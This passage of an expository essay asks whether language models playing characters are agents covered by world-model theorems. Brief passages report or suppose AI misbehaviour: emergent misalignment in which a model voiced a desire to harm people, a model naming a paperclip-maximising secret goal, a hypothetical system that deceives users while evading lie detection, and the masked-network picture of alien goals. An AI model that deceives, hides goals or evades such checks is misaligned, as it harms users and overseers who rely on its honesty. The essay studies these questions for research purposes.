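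Richens and colleagues' theorem wouldn't let us extract a transition function from such a decision-maker. Mohri and colleagues' measure of regret compares actions on a fixed sequence of states, so it doesn't test whether the decision-maker can bring about a goal state.

### Reinforcement learning with a penalty

Developers often post-train language models with reinforcement learning plus a penalty for moving away from the base model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that this has the same form as conditioning. If π₀ is the base model, π the model in training and r(x) the reward for an output x, the training maximises

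E[r(x)] − β · KL(π, π₀).

The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(x)/π₀(x)) over the outputs of π, and β is the weight of the penalty. The best possible model is

π\*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To prove this, one can rewrite the objective as β ln Z − β · KL(π, π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is highest when π equals π\*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes the same proof for whole sequences of an agent's states.

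In this formula, the base model's probability replaces the action's frequency in the logs, and exp(r/β) replaces the action's chance of success. If the reward is the logarithm of that chance and β is 1, the two formulas are identical. If the reward is instead 1 for an acceptable text and 0 for any other, training multiplies the odds of an acceptable text over an unacceptable one by about 2.7 when β = 1, and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1. As β approaches zero, the trained model approaches the base model conditioned on writing an acceptable text. Hubinger and colleagues describe a strong penalty (large β) as a modest update on the evidence, and a weak one as treating the evidence as absolute truth.

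With graded rewards, a weak penalty concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring texts. With no penalty, the optimal model produces only the texts with the highest reward, even if many others are nearly as good. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse.

In an uncertain environment, training can change how likely an agent is to take each action, but not how likely each outcome is after that action. The reward for an action is therefore an average over its possible outcomes. In the gambling example, the gamble's average of −2.5 includes the losses, whereas conditioning on a payoff of 1 ignores them. The table applies the formula to the two routes, which have success rates of 0.9 and 0.6. The base model takes the better route 10% of the time, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

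| Penalty weight β | Chance of taking the better route | Chance of success | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no reinforcement learning | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.290 |
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.256 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.103 |
| 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.007 |

Conditioning the base model on success gave a regret of 0.286, which in this example corresponds to a β of 0.74. Weakening the penalty moves the model from imitating the record towards always taking the better route. Regret can then fall low enough for the theorems about agents to apply, though the model is no longer a pure predictor.

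The formula describes the best possible result, which training only approximates. According to Hubinger and colleagues, using an explicit penalty often gives about the same result in practice as stopping training once the model has moved a set distance from the base model.

As the penalty weakens, an observer also learns less about the environment from each choice. At β = 0.1, an observer who knows β and the base model's probabilities can use the odds of the model taking each route to calculate that their success rates differ by 0.3. Near β = 0, the model takes the better route almost every time whether the difference is 0.3 or 0.03, so the observer needs a series of diagnostic goals to measure the difference.

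## What do simulator and persona accounts say a language model is?

Conditioning a predictor on success is one way to get purposeful choices from it, but users more often condition it on a speaker. If a prompt introduces a careful engineer, the probable continuations are things a careful engineer would write, and the text reads as if someone with beliefs and goals wrote it. A **persona** is a character like this, whose words or actions a language model produces.

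Researchers' accounts of what a language model is differ mainly on where the agent is, if there is one. It could be the network, the character the model plays, an imagined author, or the loop that connects the model to its readers.

### A rule that runs agents

janus (2022), in *Simulators*, compares a language model to the laws of physics. The same laws govern rocks and people, and the laws have no goals, although people do. On this account, the network is a **simulator**, a general rule for continuing text, and the characters and events in the text are **simulacra**. Any agents are among the simulacra.

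janus argues that the policy and the agent are distinct in a language model, though the usual picture of an AI agent does not separate them. Characters vanish when the scene changes, and two characters with opposite aims can share a scene. The network continues the text whether characters succeed or fail. janus generalises this as the **prediction orthogonality thesis**, which holds that a predictive model can simulate agents with any goals and any level of skill, up to the limit of the model's own power. A lower log loss therefore need not produce a better agent.

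janus had seen no evidence for some users' view that such a model is an agent that only wants to play roles. janus argues that an agent that valued accurate prediction would try to make text easier to predict and would resist being switched off. Pretraining rewards neither behavior, so the agent behind the roles is an extra assumption.

In the simulator account, repeated sampling from the model is a simulation whose state is the text. This doesn't imply that the network contains a working copy of the Earth and steps it forward. The rule for extending the text also isn't a transition function in the theorems' sense. For the cart logs, it covers the controller's presses as well as the cart's movements, so it is a joint model like the one Baltieri and colleagues describe.

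The word can also make prediction sound easier than it is. Suppose a web page lists large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. The author chose the primes and multiplied them, but a predictor reads the product first and has to factor it. Predicting a writer can therefore take more skill than the writer had, and the network may need methods that no character in the text uses.

### An author inferred from the text

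In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) treats the text's author as the agent. Authors have beliefs and desires, and they write with the intention of communicating something. A language model is given only the words, but it can predict the rest of a document better if it infers what kind of author wrote the beginning. Andreas claims that models sometimes infer partial representations of an author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations shape the text that follows much as an author's state of mind shapes what the author writes.

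Andreas illustrates both claims with an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of propositions (A), a third believe another (B), and a third believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. He trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, without labeling their authors. A probe of the network's state at the fifth token identified the type of author 98% of the time.

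This is about as good as possible if the two sets are equal in size and do not overlap, and each token is one proposition. An author who believes everything then has a 1 in 16 chance of drawing the first five propositions from a single set. When that happens, an ideal reader would mistake that author for a more consistent one, and so be wrong about one article in 48.

Andreas then set the network's starting state to the average state for articles by A-type authors. The network produced A-type text 89% of the time and mixed the two sets the rest of the time.

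In a real example from 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews. One unit tracked whether a review was favourable, and predicted the ratings of film reviews with 92% accuracy. Fixing that unit at a high or low value changed the tone of the reviews the network wrote.

Andreas concludes that the encyclopedia model as a whole is not an agent, because its articles contradict one another, but that the right internal state makes it act like one of its authors. Neither experiment tests whether an inferred author can plan. An A-type author repeats beliefs and doesn't have to choose actions to achieve a goal.

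### A role that nobody has settled on

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) describe a chatbot built on a base model as playing a role it hasn't chosen in advance. They illustrate this with the game of 20 questions, in which a user asks the model to think of an object and then guesses with yes-or-no questions. When the user gives up, the model names an object that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object that also fits, so it can't have settled on one at the start.

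Shanahan and colleagues think the same is true of characters. The model maintains what they call a superposition, which is a probability distribution over the characters that fit the text so far. For an ideal predictor, this is an ordinary weighted average:

P(next token | text) = Σ P(next token | character, text) · P(character | text).

Suppose half the cart logs come from a controller who presses R on 90% of steps, and half from one who presses R on 10%. An ideal predictor starts a new log by giving R a probability of 0.5. If the engineer samples a press and gets R, the predictor's weight on the first controller (the probability that this controller produced the log) rises to 0.9, and the probability of another R rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. After two Rs, the weight is 0.99, and the predictor continues the log almost exactly as the first controller would, only because the random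 samples happened to be R.

On this view, a character can at least appear to have beliefs and goals, while the simulator has none. Shanahan and colleagues use the distinction to separate three kinds of false statement without attributing beliefs to the network. A model that is making things up changes its answer each time the user regenerates it, while a model playing a sincere character with outdated information gives much the same answer every time. For example, a model whose training data ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup would consistently name France as the reigning champions. A model playing a deceiver would give different answers to people who know different things, so a user could detect the deception by posing as several people.

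They warn against taking much comfort from the idea that the model is only role-playing. If the model can send email or use a bank account, fraud by the character it plays costs the victim real money. A model that keeps private notes can also commit to an object by writing it down at the start of the game.

### A loop through the world

Another account draws on active inference, a theory of the brain. In this theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and reduces its errors by revising its beliefs and by acting to make its predictions come true. A language model resembles the part that predicts, but it also affects the world, because people read and publish what it writes.

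The model lacks timely feedback, because the effects of its text reach it only when developers train a new version on later data. For example, a model might find an unusually clear way to explain a formula. If users repeat the explanation in papers and blogs, the next training run strengthens whatever computation produced it. This kind of feedback doesn't require the model to have a goal, and it also occurs when developers retrain the warehouse model each month on logs it has influenced.

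On this account, agency comes in degrees and belongs to the whole loop, including the readers and the training process. Live internet access or continual training would tighten the loop. Supporters expect this to make models represent themselves more fully and make the world match their predictions more closely, though this is speculative.

### The Assistant as the agent

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extend the earlier accounts to finished chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude. All three work at Anthropic. They make two claims:

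- During pretraining, a language model learns to simulate many personas, based on the real people, fictional characters and AI systems in its data.
- Post-training refines one of these personas, the **Assistant**, and people who use the chatbot are mainly interacting with that character.

On this view, the agent is the Assistant, which is something like a character in a story that the network generates. Marks and colleagues think it is reasonable to explain the Assistant's behaviour in terms of its beliefs and goals, even if explaining the network that way would be a mistake.

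Their first kind of evidence is how models generalise from training. If training works by selecting a persona, each example is evidence about what sort of character would give that answer. This could explain emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They trained a model to write insecure code, and in unrelated conversations it began to produce text expressing a desire to harm people. The effect disappeared when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, which would make writing it evidence of obedience rather than malice. In another experiment, training a model to use archaic names for birds led it to answer that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the nineteenth century.

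One critic objects that the account could have explained the opposite result just as well. Most people who write insecure code are careless, so a model trained on such code might have become a careless but well-meaning programmer.

| Kind of programmer | Share before training | Chance of a security flaw in each example | Share after one flawed example | Share after five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
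| Careless | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| Malicious | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.93 |

Carelessness is the best explanation after one example of flawed code, but malice is the best after five, because careless programmers rarely make a mistake every time. If careless programmers wrote flawed code as often as malicious ones, 90% of the time, the malicious share would never rise above 5%. The account therefore makes a firm prediction only if someone estimates these numbers before running the experiment. The archaic bird names are better evidence because few modern writers use them.

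The second kind of evidence is behaviour that resembles characters in the pretraining data. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained why humans crave sugar, it referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending business told a customer it would deliver in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, the model gave the goal as making paperclips, the stock example of a dangerous AI's goal. Marks and colleagues consider it very unlikely that post-training rewarded that goal.

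The third kind of evidence comes from inside the networks. Wang and colleagues found a feature in GPT-4o that controls emergent misalignment. The model misbehaved more when they strengthened the feature and less when they weakened it. It also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Lu and colleagues found a direction in several models' activations that separates the Assistant from other characters. This direction was present in the base models, where it seemed to represent helpful, professional people. This is stronger evidence than the models' behaviour because it links the Assistant to representations that existed before post-training. Marks and colleagues caution that features left over from pretraining may simply be easier for current tools to find.

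Some behaviour doesn't resemble any plausible character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its private reasoning that the equation was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then reversed itself. Marks and colleagues suspect that the network was portraying the Assistant badly, as an actor might when given contradictory directions. This is plausible, but the persona account becomes hard to refute if every odd output counts as a bad portrayal. They say that text serving some purpose other than portraying the character would count against the account, as if a novelist used the numbers in a character's dialogue to send coded messages.

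### Agency outside the Assistant

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant is the only agent and describe a range of possibilities. They use "agency" to mean, roughly, having preferences about the future, reasoning about consequences and acting to bring about the preferred outcome.

| Picture | Where the agency is | Would understanding the Assistant be enough to predict the chatbot? |
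|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Only in the personas that the network runs | Yes |
| Router | In the personas, plus a simple mechanism that switches between them | Not always |
| Actor | In a second persona that plays the Assistant | Only if it plays the part faithfully |
| Narrative | Arguably in the story, or its implied author | Not if the plot turns against the Assistant's intentions |
| Masked creature | In the network itself, which may have alien goals | No |

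The last picture, popular among AI researchers, is of a tentacled monster called a shoggoth wearing a friendly mask. It represents a network that plays the Assistant for its own reasons and could stop. In the operating-system picture, the network has no stake in what the Assistant does, just as physics has no stake in what people do.

With a router, a system could pursue a goal that none of its personas has. Suppose developers train a chatbot to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn to portray a character who knows about them but lies and says it doesn't. Or, whenever the subject comes up, it might switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. That character answers honestly, so a search for signs of lying could find nothing, even though the system as a whole deceives the user.

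Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect most of a language model's agency to be in its personas. First, post-training may mostly draw out abilities the base model already has. Second, a network that can already simulate goal-directed people can reuse that ability instead of learning goal-directed behaviour from scratch, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers.

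Evidence from outside the usual chat format is mixed. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a plain-text request for a poem about cats, without the chat format, it continued the text as if the request were part of a computer file, as a base model might. This is evidence against the view that an agent with its own goals is behind every output.

In a second test, however, the researchers wrote the start of a user's message, promising one task if a coin landed heads and another if it landed tails, and had the model complete it. In one version, heads meant a probability puzzle that Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes, and tails meant helping to poison a water supply. The model continued with heads 88% of the time and tails 1%. Across 50 variants, it systematically favoured the outcome the Assistant would prefer, while its base model usually gave heads and tails about equal chances.

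A pure predictor of coin tosses would not do this, but the result doesn't show where the agency comes from. The network might have preferences of its own, or the Assistant's traits might have carried over into the network's portrayal of the user. The network might also have learned to expect stories that turn out as the Assistant would like. Marks and colleagues don't think their observations decide between these accounts.

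### A model that reads its own words

A chatbot's reply also creates a much faster loop than the one through the internet, because each token the chatbot writes becomes part of its input for the next. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) tested whether models respond differently to text they wrote themselves. They measured the entropy of the next-token probabilities, H = −Σ p ln p, which is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens.

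They report that entropy is three to four times lower when post-trained models process their own text than when they process other text. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the median was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies, about the entropy of a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 0.997 and 0.003. On ordinary web text, it was 1.74 nats, equivalent to choosing among nearly six equally likely tokens. This comparison exaggerates the effect of authorship, because the two kinds of text also differ in content and format.

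In a better-controlled test, Asvin G. and Lindsey used answers to the same 20 questions from five chat models. Llama had the lowest entropy on its own answers, whether they appeared as the Assistant's turn, as the user's turn or without any chat format. The Llama base model showed no such difference. To check whether Llama's answers were simply easier to predict, they measured all five models' entropy on one another's answers. Each model had the lowest entropy on its own answers. The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in those with about 70 billion.

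They then measured the effect after each stage of training in OLMo-3, an open model with 32 billion parameters.

| Latest training stage | Own text in the Assistant's turn | Own text in the other two formats |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Essentially no difference | Essentially no difference |
| Imitation of chosen answers | Lower entropy than on others' text | Higher entropy than on others' text |
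| Training on preferences between answers | Lower | Lower |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | Lower, by a wider margin | Lower, with the largest increase in the margin |

Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret this as a shift from simulating a character to enacting one. A pure predictor has to spread its probability over everything a writer might plausibly say next, but a system that produces the text can decide what to say, which makes the next tokens more predictable.

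Their experiments on choosing a topic fit this reading. They sampled 50 replies to each of eight prompts that asked Llama to think of a food, a sport, a philosopher and so on. For all eight, the chat model concentrated on fewer topics than the base model. They then prompted the model about one particular topic, such as haggis, and inserted the opening of its reply after the open-ended prompt. The chat model's entropy was higher when this opening followed the open-ended prompt than when it followed the prompt about the topic. For the base model it was lower, perhaps because the opening narrowed down what the text was about.

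Training a model to imitate chosen answers was enough to lower its entropy on its own text in the Assistant's turn. This training minimises log loss on recorded text, as pretraining does, and doesn't train the model on the consequences of its outputs. The drop in entropy alone therefore doesn't show that the model is acting to bring anything about.

A simpler mechanism may explain part of the effect. If H is the entropy before a token and S is the token's surprise (the log loss on it), the change in entropy was roughly

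ΔH/H ≈ a · (S − H)/H + β.

Unsurprising tokens therefore make the model more certain about what follows. The value of a was similar in the base and chat models, but β was strongly negative only in chat format, where entropy fell even after tokens exactly as surprising as expected. When the researchers altered the model's internal representation of surprise, its entropy changed accordingly. A model's own text usually contains few surprising tokens, so some of what looks like self-recognition may be a response to familiar text.

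The chat model could also report that researchers had inserted the opening of its reply, but by a different mechanism. It stopped reporting the insertion when its stored representation of the user's question was replaced with one that matched the inserted topic. Changing only the part of the representation that involved surprise had no effect, while changing the rest had the full effect. The model therefore seems to compare the reply with what the question led it to intend to say, and to do so only when asked.

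Asvin G. and Lindsey don't know how models identify their own text, or how surprise changes the models' certainty. Writing style, the Assistant's character and stored intentions may all contribute. The effect also appeared when the models played a pirate or a scientist, but in Llama it was strongest for the default Assistant, which suggests this persona has a special status.

### Heavier reinforcement learning

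The simulator account best fits base models, which janus and Shanahan et al. were mainly describing. Shanahan et al. acknowledge that the distinction between simulator and character may no longer hold after fine-tuning. One critic of the persona selection model expects reinforcement learning to change future systems so much that separating the Assistant from the network becomes misleading. Training might also keep the Assistant but alter it until it no longer resembles any character in the pretraining data.

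Reinforcement learning can create agents without personas. Networks that start from random weights have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level with no human games to imitate. Marks and colleagues cite this example and expect more post-training to create more opportunities for agents of this kind to emerge. They also mention evidence that small pretrained models can learn to solve hard chess puzzles almost from scratch during fine-tuning. Still, their impression, which was not based on a measurement, was that their account did not get worse at predicting behaviour in 2025, even though post-training grew substantially that year.

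The persona account may also stay useful for longer because future pretraining data will contain more text about earlier chatbots, which will give networks more AI characters to draw on. The account seems most likely to fail where human characters offer little guidance, such as in a system that controls hundreds of factories from raw sensor readings.

The enaction study doesn't settle what heavy reinforcement learning does either. It used simple questions and models much less capable than the most advanced ones, whereas an agent doing a task reads its own text mixed with files and the output of software tools. Asvin G. and Lindsey think reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs could still produce a different kind of self-recognition from the one they found.

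## Is a predictor playing an agent covered by the theorems?

Richens and colleagues define an agent as any map from histories and goals to actions, and their proof holds whatever the agent's architecture or training. A language model playing a goal-directed character can be part of such a map, so we can apply the theorems without deciding whether the agent is the network, the character or the loop that connects the model to its readers. Whether a theorem implies anything about the agent depends on how well the character achieves its goals, and next-token training doesn't guarantee that it will achieve them well.

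### The model, its prompt and its sampling rule

A language model's weights turn text into probabilities for the next token. To make a policy from them, an engineer has to add a prompt that states the goal and the history, a rule for picking a token, and a way to carry out the chosen action. The resulting system maps histories and goals to actions, so if the theorems apply, they apply to that system rather than to the weights alone.

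One set of weights can therefore give many policies. Suppose an archive contains logs of attempts at ten-try goals with the worn cart, whose motor probability p_R is 0.7. An expert produced 60% of the logs and always made the better first press. A novice produced the other 40% and always pressed L first. Both then carried out the ten tries properly. If an engineer connects an ideal predictor of this archive to the cart, the resulting policy depends on the prompt and the sampling rule.

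| Prompt | Rule for choosing the press | Worst regret | Outsider's estimate of p_R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't say who is at the controls | Sample at random | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| Doesn't say who is at the controls | Take the most probable | 0 | 0.65 |
| Names the expert | Either | 0 | 0.65 |
| Names the novice | Either | 1 | 0.95 |

The novice's policy accurately simulates an incompetent controller, so it has the novice's regret. Making the network a better predictor wouldn't lower that regret, because the network would only copy the novice more exactly. Conditioning on success as well would favour the better press, but regret could still be high.

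In the first row, the prompt leaves the predictor with a mixture of the expert and the novice. Because of the novice's share, the predictor gives the wrong press a probability of 0.4 at every threshold from 7 upwards. The resulting regret is below one half, so Cifuentes's theorem for random policies applies, but its error bound for ten tries is 0.49. Always taking the most probable press removes the novice's influence here, though it would have removed the expert's if most of the logs had come from the novice.

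### Goals that the character misreads, refuses or drops

The theorems also assume that the agent receives the goal it is judged on. If a character reads "at most k" as "fewer than k", it switches from L to R at a threshold of 8 instead of 7, so the outsider's estimate is 0.75 instead of 0.65. Its regret at 7 is 0.38, even though it acts perfectly on the goal as it read it.

A character may also refuse a request. In the proof by Richens and colleagues, an agent whose first action is neither of the two on offer has no chance of meeting the goal, so its regret is 1. The same is true of a chatbot that declines. A chatbot has no reason to refuse to press buttons on a cart, but the theorem needs a goal for every action in every state, including harmful actions. To find out how often a certain phishing email gets past a spam filter, the outsider would have to ask the agent to send it repeatedly.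 A well-trained chatbot declines, so the outsider can't learn about the filter from its choices, even though the network might forecast the filter's behaviour accurately.

A character has more time to drift when its goal is long. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) cites evidence that models return to their default assistant persona over long interactions, and warns that differences between characters may seem vivid at first but disappear when the topic or stakes change. On the worn cart, a ten-try goal takes about 23 presses. A character that gives up at an average rate of 1% per press would abandon about a fifth of ten-try goals and nearly nine-tenths of hundred-try goals.

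This matters because the error bound for deterministic agents depends on (n − 1)(1 − δ), where n is the goal depth and δ is the regret. Deeper goals tighten the bound only if the success rate falls more slowly than the depth rises. Suppose a deterministic character makes every first press correctly but gives up at this rate, perhaps after unlucky runs of failed presses. The error bound for p_R falls to a minimum of about 0.11 at around 46 tries, then rises past 0.5 before 300 tries.

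The outsider could still estimate p_R from such a character's first presses, since it gives up only after making them. The estimate would be good even where the theorem no longer guarantees it, because giving up adds to the character's regret but the extraction procedure uses only its opening choice.

### A character with a false belief

Suppose the character is a proud engineer who believes that R moves the cart 90% of the time, when the true figure is 70%. The engineer understands every goal, pursues it to the end and calculates perfectly.

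| Threshold k | True chance of at most k successes | Chance according to the engineer | First press | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.350 | 0.013 | L | 0 |
| 7 | 0.617 | 0.070 | L | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.851 | 0.264 | L | 0.82 |
| 9 | 0.972 | 0.651 | R | 0 |

The engineer switches at 9, so the outsider's estimate is (9 − 0.5)/10 = 0.85. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the actual error is 0.15 and the theorem permits an error of 0.35 with a regret of 0.82 and a depth of 21.

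The mistake increases regret much more when goals are deeper. With 100 tries and a threshold of 89, the engineer still bets on more than 89 successes, which has a probability of about 1.6 in a million. Regret is then so close to 1 that the permitted error exceeds 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing. A character that keeps a fixed false belief can't keep its regret below a fixed limit as goals get ever deeper.

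Richens and colleagues describe a variant of their theorem that suits this character better. It replaces the true probabilities in the regret condition with those of the agent's own model, M:

P_M(goal | π) ≥ (1 − δ) · max P_M(goal | π′), where the maximum is over all policies π′.

The rest of the theorem is unchanged, and the procedure now returns M with bounded error. Judged by the engineer's own beliefs, every press in the table is the best one, so δ is zero. For a belief of 0.9 at depth 21, the error bound is 0.095, and the estimate of 0.85 is off by only 0.05. The outsider has recovered an approximation of what the engineer believes.

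The variant assumes that the agent has a model and acts consistently with it. We can therefore use it to measure a character's beliefs, but not to prove that the character has any. We also can't tell from the presses which version of the theorem to use, because an expert on a new cart with a p_R of 0.9 would make the same presses as the mistaken engineer on the worn one, and only the results would distinguish them.

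### Do characters act on the beliefs they state?

The engineer in the example always acts on the false belief, but characters played by real language models are less consistent. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play 15 historical personas, including Darwin. They tested the models on false claims that people of the time accepted, such as the claim that a luminiferous ether carries light.

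They put each claim into the character's reply and then challenged it ("Are you sure? Many experts disagree."). They also asked questions whose answers depended on the claim, to see whether the model would reason from it. They then trained probes on the model's activations to distinguish true statements from false ones, and scaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

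The table gives their results for Llama 3.3 70B, which had already undergone post-training. The last row is a comparison with emergent misalignment, where narrow training on bad behaviour makes a model misbehave broadly. That row also uses different claims, and its probe figure is for falsehoods such as the denial of historical atrocities.

| Method | Defended the claim when challenged | Reasoned from the claim | Shift towards "true" on the probe's scale |
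|---|---|---|---|
| Training on 300 answers in character | 14% | 35% | 0.05 |
| Deeper character training | 62% | 70% | 0.12 |
| Emergent misalignment | 56% | 82% | 0.28 |

The model trained on 300 answers gave the character's identity correctly 98% of the time, so a failure to adopt the role doesn't explain the low figures. It often withdrew a claim while staying in character. Prompting alone also changed what the model said without changing the probe's readings much. Sturgeon and colleagues caution that the probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model treats it as true.

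Of these tests, reasoning from a claim is the most similar to choosing a first press. If the engineer acted on the false belief 35% of the time and on the true figure otherwise, Nayebi's estimator would return 0.72, and the worst regret would be 0.29. At 70%, the figures would be 0.79 and 0.58. A shallow character is therefore the more competent agent in this example, and its choices are better evidence about the cart than about the belief it professes.

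*Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) found similar gaps in a trust game. A player receives $10 and decides how much to send to a partner, who receives triple that amount and chooses how much to return. The researchers asked three models how traits such as age or openness would affect the amount sent, then had the same models role-play 50 people with different traits.

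The models correctly predicted whether more open characters would send more or less than others in the simulations. But they misjudged how much of the variation openness would explain by 54 to 56 percentage points. Giving the models a belief chosen by the researchers tended to worsen the match between beliefs and behaviour. Forecasts of a single character's actions also tended to become less accurate further into the game. This evidence is indirect, because the beliefs concern how people behave rather than how an environment responds, but it counts against assuming that a character's choices follow a stated model closely enough for the variant theorem to recover that model.

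### Many models from one predictor

Suppose the archive contains the mistaken engineer and also a pessimist, who believes that R works only half the time and switches at a threshold of 5. An outsider who prompts the predictor to play the engineer recovers 0.85 as the probability that R works, and prompting it to play the pessimist gives 0.45. If the logs also record the cart's movements, the predictor gives "1" a probability of 0.7 after "0, R", so neither extracted model is the predictor's best estimate of the motor.

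If each character produced half the logs and the prompt doesn't identify which one is acting, the predictor gives L and R equal probability at thresholds from 5 to 8. Nayebi's estimator then returns 0.65, which is the average of the two characters' estimates and the same figure an expert would give. The mixture's worst regret is 0.41, compared with 0.82 for each character alone. Averaging cancels the characters' opposite errors, so the policy looks better informed than either of them.

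In practice, characters that share a network may differ less than this. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* describes a comparison of characters that differed only in their persona descriptions. When asked about giving honest feedback on a friend's weak draft of a novel, two of them gave much the same advice in unmistakably different voices. The paper suggests that the shared model supplies the core of the advice and the persona shapes the less central parts. If the same is true of choices in a physical task, extraction would tend to return similar world models whichever character the prompt names.

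### Goals stated in ordinary language

The theorem on partial world models by Khetarpal and colleagues, which covers agents that achieve the intents of whole manoeuvres such as picking up a block, comes closer to instructions a person might give. It also tolerates occasional failures. It measures regret as a difference in probability instead of a fraction, and allows the agent to exceed a limit ζ on some goals, with probability at most q for each. The chance that the recovered model's error for a transition reaches φ + ε is then at most

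ρ^(Nε) / (1 − ρ), where φ = ½ √((1 + ζ) / (N(1 − ζ))) and ρ = 2√(q(1 − q)).

N is the number of tries, and q must be below one half. If N is 100 and ζ and q are both 0.1, the chance of an error of 0.155 or more is at most 1.5%. If q rises to 0.3, the formula gives a bound above 1, which puts no limit on that chance.

The proof assumes that failures on different goals are independent, but failures caused by the same false belief are not. On hundred-try goals, the mistaken engineer exceeds a ζ of 0.1 at every threshold from 71 to 89, or 19 of the 100 thresholds. If these failures were independent and q were 0.2, the chance of an error of 0.19 would be at most about 25% by the formula. The engineer's error is that large every time, because one belief causes all 19 failures. Low average failure is therefore better evidence about a careless character than about a mistaken one.

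Khetarpal and colleagues present the intents as language-conditioned, but their proof uses the same either-or goals, written in formal logic, as the proof by Richens and colleagues. The proof still requires the policy to succeed at those goals, whatever the wording of the request.

Their experiments took place in a simulator, where a robot arm had to move blocks close to each other. A pretrained language model predicted the state that would follow each manoeuvre. In the basic version, the search considered any manoeuvre. In the second, the language model first listed the manoeuvres it judged possible, and in the third, a program listed them correctly. The search could run only four simulations. The results for three blocks, averaged over four runs, were:

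| Manoeuvres considered | Search score | Steps to finish the task |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0.0 | More than 10 (never finished) |
| Those the language model listed | 3.75 | 5 |
| Those the program listed | 5.0 | 2 |

With five blocks, restricting the search to the language model's list raised the average reward in the test environment from 0.79 to 1.56. With seven blocks, the average rose from −0.84 to 0.21, but with a standard deviation of 0.62 around the 0.21, so success was unreliable.

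The experiments show that a language model's predictions can be useful for acting, at least when something narrows the options. They don't test the theorem, because they use the language model as a predictor, not as the agent. The connection between predicting and acting can also be weak, since in the first row the same next-state predictor was no use to an unrestricted search.

### Long tasks as a stand-in for regret

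A prompt alone can turn a base model into a rudimentary assistant. Marks and colleagues recount that Askell and colleagues did this in 2021 by placing fourteen earlier conversations with a helpful Assistant before the user's request. The network still works as a predictive model, so it is a pure predictor playing an agent. A post-trained agent is no longer a pure predictor, but the theorems apply to it in the same way. The only difference is that there is more reason to expect low regret from it, because developers can train it on whether it succeeds.

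METR, which measures what AI systems can do, provides some of the best-known evidence of such success. A system's **time horizon** is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a person needs to do the task. In a January note on the limits of this measure, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The same month, METR (2026) released new estimates based on more tasks, but its *February 2026 progress report* describes even the larger set as nearly saturated.

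These results are strong evidence that post-trained agents can pursue goals over many steps. They aren't direct evidence about a base model with a prompt, and even for post-trained agents they don't establish the kind of regret bound the theorems need.

One problem is that a 50% success rate gives only a loose bound on error. If a competent person could always finish the tasks, that rate means an average regret of 0.5, which alone allows an average error of 0.75 under Nayebi's bound with the constant of 1.5 used earlier. An 80% success rate would allow 0.3. Both calculations are generous because they treat METR's tasks as if they were diagnostic goals.

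Software tasks differ from diagnostic goals, which all concern one environment and vary a threshold until the agent's first choice changes. A software task usually asks for a single result, and an agent may produce it without using most of what its commands can do. Scoring well on many separate tasks is closer to pursuing one goal in each of many environments than to pursuing many goals in one. The calculation by Harwood and colleagues suggests that a single goal reveals little. An agent could complete every task and still be wrong about the effect of a command that none of them needed.

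The score also depends on the choice of tasks. In an analysis of its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) counted about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and wrote that the results depend heavily on which types of task happen to be common at a given length. Other reasonable ways of fitting the data would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons for all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

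A longer horizon also doesn't mean a greater goal depth. The horizon measures how many hours of human work the system can replace, while depth counts the sub-goals that the agent must meet in sequence. A person might spend five hours finding one faulty line of code, which is a shallow goal in the theorems' sense. Pressing a button a hundred times has a depth of 201, though it takes only minutes.

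### How far the coverage goes

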